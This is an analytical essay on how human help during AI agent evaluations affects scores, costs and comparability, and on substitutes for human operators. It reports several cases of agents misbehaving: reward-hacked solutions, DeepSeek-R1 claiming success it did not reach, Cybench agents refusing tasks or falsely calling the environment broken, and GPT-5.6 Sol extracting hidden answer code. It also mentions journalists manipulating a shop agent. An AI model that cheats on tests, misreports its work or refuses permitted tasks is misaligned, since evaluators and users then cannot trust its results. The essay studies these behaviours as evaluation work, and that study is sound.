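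Even someone giving the lighter kind of guidance would be doing part of the research, not just removing an incidental obstacle, because a researcher has to recognise when a solution only appears to work. The guided result still has some value as an early warning, since a later version of the agent might succeed alone if reward hacking is a habit that a little more training would remove. The agent will need a person for longer if it can't tell a real solution from a fake one.

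The guided attempt's success could also be due to luck. Suppose that each agent had one attempt alone, Claude Code had one more with guidance, and only the guided attempt succeeded. If guidance had no effect and all three attempts were equally likely to succeed, the chance that the single success was the guided attempt would still be one in three.

Further runs could separate the person's contribution from the agent's. In one set, the operator would only be allowed to reject reward-hacked solutions. In another, the evaluators would give a weaker agent the full plan from the successful run. If the weaker agent also succeeded, the original success was probably due mostly to the plan. The original agents ran on subscriptions that cost $20 to $200 a month, so the main expense of the extra runs would be the operator's time.

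### Human roles in ten evaluations

The survey by Kapoor and colleagues covers ten open-world evaluations from February 2025 to March 2026 and assigns each a human role.

| Evaluation | Task for the agents | Length | Human role | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Plays Pokémon | Play the video game *Pokémon Red* | Weeks | Setup-only | Not disclosed |
| AI Village | Pursue open-ended goals such as raising money for charity | Months | Setup-only | About $50,000 a year |
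| Project Vend | Run a small shop | Weeks | Monitoring | Not disclosed |
| Cursor browser | Build a web browser | 1 week | Setup-only | $10,000 to $50,000 |
| C compiler | Build a compiler that can handle the Linux kernel | 2 weeks | Monitoring | About $20,000 |
| Epoch AI office tasks | Build a web interface, write an article and move another between websites | Hours | Setup-only | $20 to $200 a month |
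| Codex design tool | Build a design program | About 25 hours | Setup-only | About $200 |
| vinext | Rebuild Next.js, a framework for making websites | About 1 week | Collaborative | About $1,100 |
| Training a computer | Train a transformer to act as a computer | Hours to days | Mixed | $20 to $200 a month |
| Nanochat autoresearch | Speed up the training of a small language model | Days | Collaborative | Under $100 |

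Half of the evaluations have the label "setup-only". If the labels are right, people did not help during those runs.

The paper does not define the labels, however, and its main text is sometimes inconsistent with them. The text reports human intervention in Claude Plays Pokémon, but the table labels the run "setup-only". This discrepancy affects what we can conclude about the agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent about 80 hours stuck in one part of the game, while most children finish the whole game in about 25 hours. Any later progress was the agent's own if nobody helped, but if somebody did, the agent might have been stuck for even longer without them.

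The text also describes the C compiler as a run with human intervention, but the table lists only "monitoring". Nanochat autoresearch is listed as "collaborative", but the text reports that the agent had full autonomy to change the network's design and training settings in five-minute experiments. The collaboration may have come before or after those experiments. The table therefore doesn't show how many of the ten agents received help while they were working.

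A single label can also hide important changes to an agent's setup. In the Cursor browser project, the agents first worked as a flat group, which collapsed to two or three effective agents, and were then reorganised into a hierarchy. The survey doesn't specify who made this change or whether it happened during the final run. If a person stopped the agents, diagnosed the problem and restarted them with a better structure, the "setup" included a solution to one of the project's hardest problems.

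Some human help comes from materials that people prepared before the run. The vinext agent reproduced 94% of the features of Next.js for about $1,100, but it could check its work against the extensive tests that people had written for the original framework. Although this help required no intervention during the run, an agent asked to build a new framework from scratch would not have it.

People other than the operators can also affect a run. Anthropic and Andon Labs set up Project Vend to see whether an agent could run a shop, and customers were part of the test. In the second phase, staff at the *Wall Street Journal* manipulated the agent into giving away its stock. An evaluator shouldn't list their messages as help or remove them, because dealing with dishonest customers is part of running a shop.

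Kapoor and colleagues conclude from the survey that human intervention often determines whether a run succeeds. They may be right, but the survey describes only one of its ten evaluations, the training experiment, both with and without guidance. We can learn little from comparing the others by human role, because they also differ in task, model and budget. For example, the collaborative vinext project had a more recent model and a much better specification than the Pokémon run, and either could explain why it went better.

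### Missing comparisons and self-reported results

The App Store log does not show whether the agent would have found its access key without the team member's suggestion.

An evaluator can estimate the effect of help by giving it at random. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) develops this idea for agents on long tasks, using random interventions at different points within a single run. For example, whenever an agent appeared to be stuck, the operator could flip a coin to decide whether to send a hint. The method needs only the agent's inputs and outputs, so outside evaluators could use it on commercial models.

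Giving help at random would be difficult in a run like the App Store one, because the agent asked for few hints and there would be little to compare. Randomly refusing to approve the two-factor prompt would also be pointless, since the agent clearly can't approve it itself. Random help is better suited to tasks in which the same kind of difficulty comes up many times.

There were also too few interventions to support general claims about why agents need help. One of the five in the App Store run was avoidable. If those five were a random sample of interventions from many similar runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of avoidable interventions would be 0.5% to 72%. The real uncertainty is greater, because all five came from one agent working on one app.

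These runs also do not show which model is more capable. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in the App Store run, and the newer Opus 4.8 failed in both research runs, but Kirgis and colleagues attribute the contrast to the tasks. They say agents are now good at engineering and other work with checkable results, and much worse at open-ended research. The three runs fit that explanation, but they also fit several others, such as Apple having a lower standard than NeurIPS.

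The people who design an open-world evaluation usually also decide when to help the agent, classify the help and write the report, so the evaluation is not independent. Several of the original authors who graded the research papers were also co-authors of the evaluation, and they knew that AI had written what they were grading. Papailiopoulos, who led the training experiment, is a co-author of the survey that describes it. An outside evaluator might have separated the agent's work from the helper's differently, though this does not mean that the results are wrong.

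Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of the core team are known for arguing that AI is unlikely to improve itself into a runaway superintelligence soon, and they acknowledge that this could have affected both the design and the interpretation. Before sharing any results, the team asked twelve collaborators for predictions. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine expected at least one agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, which did not happen. These forecasts make it harder to claim afterwards that the whole outcome was obvious.

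Public logs are the best check on evaluators' reports of their own help, because other people can look for interventions that the evaluators missed or classified too generously. The CRUX team released the full logs of the App Store run. It withheld the detailed logs of the alarm run because the original paper was still not public, so outsiders cannot yet examine the 14 resets or judge how much context the agent lost each time.

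## Why intervening by hand does not scale to hundreds of tasks

An operator helping one agent with one task can check the logs daily and answer each request. Premise 4 of the argument for intervening is that nobody can do this for a whole benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues assert this without measuring it, and they do not report how long people spent watching or helping the agent in the App Store run.

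The operator has to notice that a run is stuck, diagnose the cause, act on it, and repeat all this for every new model and every repeat run. The effort of acting is the easiest to estimate, and it is often one of the smaller parts of the work.

### A budget for 6,000 runs

Suppose evaluators compare four agents on a benchmark of 500 tasks and run each agent three times on every task to reduce the effect of luck. That makes 500 × 4 × 3 = 6,000 runs.

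Kapoor and colleagues found that roughly 40% of failures on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard involved a barrier. If half of the 6,000 runs fail and 40% of those failures involve a barrier, 1,200 runs need help. At ten minutes each, that takes 200 hours, or five working weeks for one person. If instead half of all runs need two interventions of 15 minutes, the total is 1,500 hours, which is most of a working year.

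Somebody also has to watch the runs to know when to intervene. If each run lasts two hours and an operator can watch ten at once, watching 6,000 runs adds 6,000 × 2 / 10 = 1,200 hours, six times the lower estimate for the interventions themselves.

Watching ten runs at once may be optimistic. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several coding agents in parallel for *ParallelPilot*. Eight of them typically ran three sessions at a time. Each developer's maximum was between three and eight, although one also described handing small, isolated jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. Even with so few agents, developers missed moments when one had stalled or was waiting for an answer. They were also planning the work and reviewing code, so an operator who only clears obstacles could probably watch more. But at three runs at a time, watching would take 4,000 hours.

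No operator could read everything ten agents write. Long and colleagues cite measurements of 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) a second for coding agents, while an average adult reads about five a second. The operator therefore has to rely on signals such as the time since each agent's last activity. Those signals don't show that an agent is stuck if it keeps resubmitting a rejected form, because it still looks busy.

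Better software helps a little. In a second study by the same team, 16 developers did short coding tasks with and without a tool that helped them plan, logged each session and showed on a dashboard which agents were waiting for a person. With the tool, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent at peak on average, but they did not feel significantly more successful at redirecting the agents.

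Evaluators could instead wait for agents to ask for help, which would remove almost all the work of watching them, but an agent will ask only if it detects that it is stuck. DeepSeek-R1, for example, often reported success on BBC pages where it had never detected the privacy banner.

Helping one agent also takes the operator's attention away from the others. In the lighter case, ten simultaneous two-hour runs need 20 minutes of help in total, which one person can manage. In the heavier case, they need 150 minutes of help within 120 minutes, so some agents would have to wait. One operator could help at most eight agents in that time, and would have no time left to watch them.

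### The cost of diagnosis

An operator can recognise a CAPTCHA in seconds, but other causes of failure take much longer to find. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked three experts to identify the agent and the step that caused the failure in each of 184 logs of failed runs by teams of agents. The experts spent 84 hours, an average of 27.5 minutes per log, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. They sometimes had to visit websites themselves to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had failed to retrieve it. An operator faces the same question when deciding whether an obstacle is incidental. Annotators for *TRAIL* (2025), another collection of agent logs, took 30 to 40 minutes per log.

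An operator would usually be faster, because clearing an obstacle doesn't require writing an explanation or finding the exact step where things went wrong. But the 27.5-minute average comes from relatively manageable logs. The team used only 30 GAIA benchmark tasks for one of its systems because that system's long logs were so hard to annotate.

If diagnosis took 27.5 minutes for each of the 1,200 runs in the lighter case, it would add 550 hours, almost three times as long as the help itself. The operator would also have to diagnose some runs that turn out not to qualify for help.

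Long runs make this harder because the cause and the visible problem can be far apart. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. The decisive error typically came about 48 steps before the end. In one run, a team of agents planning a trip recorded nightly hotel prices as totals for two nights. The agents later checked the plan repeatedly and corrected a mistake in the budget for food and activities, but left the hotel total wrong. An operator glancing at that run would have seen the agents checking their sums carefully and could have missed the error.

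### The cost of repetition

One agent's single pass over the 500 tasks accounts for a twelfth of the budget.

| Work | Assumption | One agent, one pass | Four agents, three passes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light help | One run in five, ten minutes | 17 hours | 200 hours |
| Heavy help | Half of runs, two interventions of 15 minutes | 125 hours | 1,500 hours |
| Slow diagnosis | One run in five, 27.5 minutes | 46 hours | 550 hours |
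| Watching | Ten two-hour runs at a time | 100 hours | 1,200 hours |
| Watching | Three two-hour runs at a time | 333 hours | 4,000 hours |

One person could help an agent through hundreds of tasks once in about three weeks, spending 17 hours on help and 100 hours on watching. The benchmark UpBench already includes human feedback across many jobs. Premise 4 is therefore too strong if it means that nobody could do this even once. It is much more plausible as a claim about regular testing, where monitoring and repetition take up most of the human time unless agents need a great deal of help.

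Each new model adds three passes, or 50 hours of light help and 300 hours of watching. An operator who restarts a browser that keeps crashing has to do it again next time, while an engineer who repairs it helps every later run.

Evaluators also repeat tests for reasons unrelated to new models. While building their leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 on runs of the customer-service benchmark TAU-bench. They then discovered that the examples in one scaffold came from the test itself and excluded all results that used it. They also found that a provider had replaced the model DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name, so nobody could compare results from before and after the change. If operators had helped with these runs, their hours would have been lost too.

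### Operator time and computing costs

The leaderboard shows the scale that automated testing can reach. Its 21,730 runs cost an average of $1.84 each and produced logs containing 2.5 billion tokens. A person reading at the average adult speed would need about 130,000 hours to read them, although much of the text is probably repeated because agents usually resend earlier messages to the model at each step.

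Suppose an operator costs $50 an hour. A ten-minute intervention then costs $8.33, more than the cost of four average runs. Intervening in one run in five would take 724 hours and add about $36,000, nearly doubling the bill before counting the cost of having operators watch the runs. Running agents in parallel, as the team did, also requires more operators at once. If 200 agents run together and each operator watches ten, the evaluators need 20 operators on duty.

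Because of cost, the team had already relied on single runs for most evaluations and used a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified instead of all 500 tasks. It also left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web, a web benchmark, because the tests would have cost about $20,000. A team in this position would probably get more from running each task a second time than from having an operator intervene.

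For expensive tasks, the runs would cost far more than light human help. If each of 500 tasks cost as much as the App Store run, one pass would cost about $0.5 million per agent, and all 6,000 runs would cost about $6 million. The 200 hours of light help would add only $10,000. Set-up would add more, because 500 equally varied tasks would take 4,000 hours at the App Store run's eight person-hours each. Some limits would remain however much the evaluators spent. For example, a benchmark of app submissions would send thousands of test apps to Apple's review queue.

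The need for human attention is the main obstacle to scaling when tasks are cheap to run, such as hotel searches. For tasks as expensive as publishing an app, computing costs rule out a large benchmark before the need for human attention does.

### Why assisted scores are hard to compare

Hiring more operators wouldn't make their help consistent. One operator may wait two minutes before stepping in, and another may wait twenty. A tired operator may miss a stalled run or give away an answer to save time. Operators also learn the tasks. By the third repeat, an operator may know that a certain date field confuses agents and be ready with a hint. If the evaluators test one agent in March and another in April, the second benefits from what the operators learned with the first. Operators who know which model they are helping may also be more generous to the one they expect to do well.

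Small differences in help can change a ranking. Suppose agent A completes 60% of 500 tasks without help and agent B completes 57%. If operators then rescue 10% of A's failures and 20% of B's, A's score rises to 64% and B's to 65.6%, which puts B ahead.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Completed without help | 300 (60%) | 285 (57%) |
| Failed without help | 200 | 215 |
| Rescued by operators | 20 | 43 |
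| Completed with help allowed | 320 (64%) | 328 (65.6%) |

B is now ahead. If CAPTCHAs blocked B more often than A, the new ranking may better reflect what the agents can do once they are past such obstacles. But B's operators may instead have been more willing to help. The assisted scores would be the same either way, and only the records of each intervention could help to distinguish the two explanations.

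A slight difference in how readily operators intervene could change the ranking. If operators had rescued 10% of B's 215 failures as well, B would have completed about 306 tasks. About 15 more rescues would put it ahead of A.

Extra runs would average out random differences between operators, but not remove a bias that all the operators share. Evaluators can reduce some biases by assigning operators to agents at random, mixing the order of the runs and hiding the model's name. These measures only help when comparing agents in the same study. When a new model comes out a year later, the original operators may have left, and those who remain will know the tasks better. Evaluators would have to retest the old agents alongside the new one to compare them fairly.

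Unassisted scores also drift as websites and software change, but they don't depend on who was supervising the run. Kapoor and colleagues accept that open-world evaluations cannot cleanly rank models, partly because results can vary more between runs than between agents. They can accept this because they want to find out what an agent can do. Losing a clean ranking matters much more for a benchmark, which people mainly use to compare models.

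### How far people agree about the causes of failure

Consistent help requires operators to agree on what stopped the agent. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict.

In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026), two people independently judged whether each failure was due to the agent, outside conditions or both. Their agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.71 for 150 failures reported on GitHub and 0.79 for 80 failures described in research papers. If both people used the three categories in about the same proportions as in the full GitHub collection, they would agree by chance 49% of the time, and a kappa of 0.71 would mean that they agreed on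 about 85% of the GitHub failures.

In the ranking example, disagreement at that rate would affect about 30 of B's 215 failures. If an operator decided half of those cases in B's favour and the help worked, B would move ahead.

Li and colleagues also show why such decisions are difficult. A tool call may fail because the agent invented an argument, because the outside service was down, or because the service returned a malformed response that the agent should have checked. All three can look alike to a user. In an early trial, before the team refined its rules, agreement on its classifications was only about 0.3 to 0.4, measured by kappa.

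People agree less when they have to find the origin of a failure in a long log. In *LongRCA Bench*, 22 computer science students annotated the runs, some of which had more than one annotator. Across 310 pairs of annotations, the two annotators named the same member of the agent team as responsible 66.1% of the time and chose the same step 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of pairs, the steps they chose were more than 20 apart. These figures suggest that two operators could disagree about when a run went wrong, but they don't show how well people distinguish a crashed server from an agent's mistake, because the benchmark excluded infrastructure failures.

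Other studies found better agreement when the categories were simpler or the annotators had practised using them. Two annotators for *Sentry* (2026), a method to help agents recover from failures, reached kappas of 0.82 to 0.89 on three labels before any discussion. The labels covered invalid actions, lack of progress, and claims or actions that the agent's observations did not support. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), three experts reached 0.85 on a sample of 50 runs, but only in their fifth round. They agreed more readily on failures that left concrete evidence, such as code that contradicted the agent's report, than on failures of judgement.

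For *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), annotators checked runs for 18 kinds of failure. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.66 overall, but only 12 of the 18 kinds reached 0.5. Overlapping categories make agreement harder. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) criticises *TRAIL* for having separate labels for deviating from the task and for not following instructions, which forced annotators to choose arbitrarily between them.

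Clear rules and practice would therefore make operators more consistent, though probably not on the hardest cases. These annotators all worked from records of past failures and could take their time. An operator has to decide during the run, without knowing how it will end, while other agents may also need attention. I expect operators to agree with each other less than the annotators did.

### Whether a best-case question needs hundreds of tasks

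Kapoor and colleagues have a good reply to these difficulties. Evaluators need large samples only to measure average performance, so nobody has to help with 500 tasks when a single success answers the question.

But evaluators have to choose the few tasks, and their choice can determine the result. Suppose an agent can complete 10% of a 500-task benchmark with help. If evaluators pick five tasks at random, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If they instead pick tasks they believe the agent can do, and are right four times out of five, the agent will complete about four of the five. A reader who sees only that result will greatly overestimate the agent. A sceptic who looks for tasks that are too hard for the agent could just as easily report five failures. Even honest evaluators can introduce this selection bias by choosing tasks they find interesting.

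Small samples can also miss an important ability. If only five of the 500 tasks reveal a dangerous new ability, a random sample of five will miss all of them about 95% of the time. For a small evaluation to give early warning, evaluators therefore need to suspect beforehand where to look. The App Store run worked as a warning because the team had already thought about automated spam. To find the best an agent can do across a broad field, evaluators may need to try many tasks.

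The CRUX team has taken some precautions against cherry-picking. It named several evaluation areas in advance, including AI research and AI governance, and it has published a failure as well as a success. However, it still chooses the task within each area. Random selection would be fairer, but it requires a list to draw from, and nobody has a complete list of the real-world jobs an agent might do.

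Because a benchmark provides such a list, evaluators could draw 20 of the 500 tasks at random and let operators help only with those. With four agents and three attempts per task, operators would spend about eight hours giving light help and 48 hours watching. But for an agent that completes about half of its tasks, the margin of error with 20 tasks would be roughly 20 percentage points in either direction. A sample this small might reveal a large effect of human help, but it could not distinguish A from B.

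## Substitutes for a human operator in large benchmarks

Evaluators can still use human judgement in a benchmark with hundreds of tasks by applying it before the runs, after them, or during only a few. There are six main ways to do this, and each lacks something that a human operator provides.

| Substitute | When people do the work | Can it deal with an obstacle nobody foresaw? | Does the agent continue past the obstacle? |
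|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing the environment | Before the runs | No | Yes |
| Excluding or rerunning spoiled runs | After the runs | Yes, if someone finds it in the logs | Only in a rerun |
| Hints written in advance | Before the runs | No | Yes, if the hint is enough |
| A simulated helper | Before the runs | No | Yes, if the agent asks the right question |
| Paid feedback | Between attempts | Yes | On the next attempt |
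| Help with a sample of failures | During a few runs | Yes | Yes |

### Repairing the environment beforehand

Evaluators can remove many obstacles before an agent starts, for example by installing a missing package, raising a rate limit or logging the browser in to a test account. Every agent then gets the same help in every later run. Evaluators can find these obstacles by searching the logs of a trial run for error messages. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists "command not found", permission errors and connection timeouts as signs of a faulty environment, and syntax errors in tool calls as signs of a problem with the agent.

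Faulty tasks can greatly lower a benchmark score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined the 50 airline tasks in TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. They started with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which the more capable agents did worse. Language-model judges then read the logs alongside the reference answers, without seeing the recorded results, and decided whether each agent deserved a pass. After checking the tasks by hand, the team concluded that 25 of the 50 were flawed. Nine had reference answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing those 25 tasks raised the average pass^5 (the chance that all five attempts succeed) across 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%.

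Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the benchmark had hidden about half of the agents' ability, but their figures support a narrower claim. A score of 20.8% on 50 tasks equals 10.4 tasks passed, and 40.0% on 25 tasks equals 10, so the flawed tasks contributed only 0.4. Almost all of the increase comes from halving the number of tasks. Nobody has shown that agents would pass repaired versions of the 25 flawed tasks at the same rate, and if those tasks are also harder, the rate would be lower. Still, the original score was clearly misleading, and another team had independently found many of the same faults.

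Some benchmark repairs correct errors that an operator could not. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, a collection of software tasks from METR, that led evaluators to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. An operator watching those runs would have had nothing to fix, because the error was in the grading.

Repairs can't remove obstacles that evaluators don't control, such as the CAPTCHA on Expedia. Evaluators can replace the live site with a copy, which is less realistic, or leave such tasks out. For *UpBench*, a benchmark built from jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) had freelancers check for broken links and for work that needed an unavailable account, such as a shop owner's login. As with *CAP*, leaving these tasks out means the benchmark can't measure how well agents work behind a login.

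Repairs also depend on evaluators foreseeing what will go wrong. Kirgis and colleagues argue that even rigorous evaluators can't anticipate every shortcut an agent will find in a long task. Evaluators can't anticipate every obstacle either, since an agent that takes an unusual route may reach a page nobody tested.

### Excluding or rerunning spoiled runs

Evaluators can find unforeseen obstacles by reading the logs afterwards. Dubois and colleagues divide this work into seven steps: define the purpose, organise the logs, explore them, refine the question, build a scanner (a program or language model that searches for a pattern), check the scanner against human labels, and use the results.

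Their example is Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges in which an agent must find a hidden string called a flag. They ran each challenge ten times, and the scores were unexpectedly low. When they read some of the logs, they found agents that called a step "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" missed many refusals, so they had a language model sort the logs into four categories, ranging from no refusal to persistent refusal. The model's labels matched a researcher's on 99% of 400 samples.

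While checking the scanner, the team noticed that some models gave up and claimed that the challenge was unsolvable or that the test environment was broken. The team counted this as an indirect refusal. An evaluator who believed these claims would have excluded the runs as infrastructure faults, which would have raised the score. Dubois and colleagues suggest rerunning refused tasks, but they give no scores from before and after, so the effect on the Cybench result is unknown.

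A rerun works well when the fault was temporary, such as an outage. It helps little when the same CAPTCHA will appear again, and evaluators may then prefer to exclude the run. Excluding only failed runs can bias the score, so the rule should apply to successes and failures alike. Suppose a harmless warning message appears in 40% of 1,000 runs, and half of the runs succeed whether it appears or not. An evaluator who excludes only the failed runs with the warning keeps 500 successes and 300 failures, which gives a score of 62.5%. Excluding every run with the warning leaves 300 successes and 300 failures, which gives the correct score of 50%.

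A rule that excludes spoiled runs impartially can still distort a score if those runs are more common on certain tasks. An agent has more time to hit an obstacle on a long task, so the rule may remove many of the hardest tasks.

METR (2026) had this problem in June when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, although cheating rather than obstacles spoiled the runs. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes in half of its attempts. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold, and the time horizon estimate depended on how it scored those runs.

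| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Discarding some of those runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

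An operator who saw the agent open the hidden code could have restarted the task with that route closed and found out whether the agent could solve it honestly. Someone who reads the log a week later learns only that the agent cheated. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so better wording might have prevented some of the cheating.

Log analysis still lets people judge what went wrong, and gives them more time to do it than an operator has during a run. But it can't show what the agent would have done next if an operator had stepped in. Kapoor and colleagues warn that the logs of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, and that an automated search is not guaranteed to find everything important in them.

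### Hints written in advance

An evaluator can also write the help before the runs and give it to every agent. Cybench introduced a version of this in 2024. It divides each challenge into subtasks, which are questions that lead towards the flag, and evaluators can run an agent with or without them. Even a question can be a substantial hint, because an agent asked which file contains the password learns that one of the files contains it.

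Hints avoid the inconsistency between operators because all agents receive the same text. They also let evaluators measure how much a given hint helps. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) found that giving agents public write-ups of security challenges raised the average number solved from 168 to 217. The paper describes this as a 7.4% increase, which must be a share of all the challenges, because 217 is 29% more than 168. The total would then be about 660, so agents still failed about two thirds of the challenges with the write-ups. The purpose was to collect more successful runs for training, and for that it doesn't matter how much of the solution the agent receives.

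More recently, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested agents with no hints and with two fixed levels of added information. On attacks against websites, giving agents the addresses of vulnerable pages raised the average success rate in three attempts by about 12 percentage points, and the next level added only 3. The addresses raised GPT-5.5's single-attempt success rate in the Codex scaffold from 19% to 36%. On tasks that begin after an initial break-in, a map of the network did not raise the average success rate, while hints about specific vulnerabilities raised it by 13 points.

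Comparisons like these help show where an agent has difficulty. In the website attacks, agents often failed because they couldn't find the vulnerable page, and many could exploit it once they had the address. But finding the page is part of an attacker's job, so the score with hints measures only the rest of that job, not what an agent could do with only incidental obstacles removed.

An evaluator could limit hints to incidental obstacles, for example by explaining how to get a login code. Agents that didn't need the hints would still receive them, and the hints wouldn't help with problems the evaluator hadn't foreseen.

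### A simulated helper

A language model can take the human operator's place and answer only when an agent asks. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, introduced a benchmark of this kind in early 2026. It has 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing SQL database queries. The team took tasks that leading models could usually solve and added three to five blockers to each, 1,131 in total. A blocker is information that is missing, ambiguous or contradictory. For example, one database task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick".

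The agent can ask questions through a tool called ask_human. The questions go to Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available language model that the team keeps fixed so that results stay comparable. The model compares each question with a list of blockers that people wrote for the task. If the question targets one of them, the agent receives the stored answer. Otherwise, it receives "irrelevant question". Inspect's tool for asking a person serves the same purpose, but two people might answer the same question differently.

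Most blockers become apparent only when the agent starts work. When the team gave Claude Opus 4.6 the SQL task descriptions but no access to the databases, the share of blockers it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. The team also checked that agents rarely solved the tasks without the tool and that at least one model usually solved them when given all the missing information.

The benchmark reports pass@3 and a measure of how well the agent asks. Precision P is the share of its questions that target a blocker, and recall R is the share of blockers it resolves. They combine as

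Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions, only four of them relevant, has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 14.5%, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything.

Elfeki and colleagues compared agents that had all the information from the start with agents that had to ask for it. These are the pass@3 scores:

| Model | SQL, full information | SQL, must ask | Software, full information | Software, must ask |
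|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

Part of this drop occurs because an agent must resolve every blocker in a task. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers in the SQL tasks, which have four each on average. If its chance were the same for every blocker, it would resolve all four in about 14% of attempts (0.61⁴), and at least once in three attempts 36% of the time, which is close to its actual score of 39.3%.

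Later results on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard were only slightly better. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest combined score, 27.7%, but Scale Labs ranked it joint first with three other models because the margins of error were wide.

The scores also depend heavily on instructions. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents in their developers' own scaffolds, first with default settings and then with an extra question tool and stronger guidance about asking. When told that it must ask questions or it would fail the task, Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 7% to 53% pass@3, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 rose only from 3% to 15% with its best set of instructions. It responded more to a rule against inferring the answer from existing code.

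Training can change this behaviour too. Elfeki and colleagues rewarded a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, for asking relevant questions and penalised it for asking irrelevant ones. Its pass@3 on new SQL tasks rose from 4% to 21%.

HiL-Bench therefore tests whether agents know when to ask for help, not their best-case performance, so the low scores don't mean that the agents were unable to write the code. The full-information scores are closer to a best case, and evaluators can obtain them without a helper by putting the missing details in the instructions. But these scores also partly reflect the benchmark's design, because the team chose tasks that leading models could do when fully informed.

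A simulated helper keeps an important part of human intervention, since the agent has to notice a problem, ask about it and carry on with the answer. It also treats every agent alike. But it can only supply information from its list, so it can't restart a machine or approve a login. If an agent asks about a real fault in the test, the helper will tell it that the question is irrelevant. The method also still requires human work, since every HiL-Bench task goes through five or six rounds of human review before an agent sees it.

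### Paid feedback across many jobs

UpBench is the strongest counterexample to the claim that human help cannot scale. It contains 322 real Upwork jobs, all fixed-price and fairly simple, such as translations, spreadsheets and small programs. For each job, freelancers with experience in its field wrote 5 to 20 criteria. An agent completes a job only if it meets every criterion the freelancers marked as critical or important.

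Yi and colleagues tested three agents in the same simple scaffold, with no web access. After each agent's first attempt, a freelancer marked every criterion as a pass or a fail and wrote comments. If the job failed, the agent could revise its work using those comments, and a freelancer graded it again.

| Model | Completed on the first attempt | Completed after one round of feedback | Share of retried jobs rescued |
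|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

These rates imply that people gave feedback on roughly 620 failed attempts and that about 120 of the revisions succeeded. The paper thanks eight freelancers by name. A small group of paid people can therefore help agents with hundreds of tasks, which refutes the strongest form of premise 4 of the argument for intervening.

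However, the premise concerns an operator who clears obstacles during a run, and UpBench avoids the most time-consuming part of that job, which is watching the agents and noticing when one is stuck. The freelancers work after an agent has finished, when it suits them, and a late reply doesn't use up the agent's time. Freelancers still have to repeat the work for each new agent, because comments on one agent's translation are of little use to another.

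UpBench's freelancers also give a different kind of help than an operator does. A freelancer who writes that a text must be 20 words shorter is pointing out an error in the work being tested, and the agent is then graded again on the same criteria. An operator who may help only with incidental obstacles would have to withhold that comment. UpBench measures how well agents use client feedback, so a job completed after feedback doesn't show that the agent could have completed it if only an incidental obstacle, such as a CAPTCHA, had been removed.

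It is unclear how much of the gain came from the feedback. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't give the agents a second attempt without comments, so they can't rule out that some jobs succeeded just because the agent tried again. Retries alone can have a large effect, as they did for DeepSWE-preview on software tasks. The team also didn't measure whether different freelancers would have given the same grades. All seven authors work for Upwork, which earns money when people hire freelancers and so has a financial interest in finding human feedback valuable.

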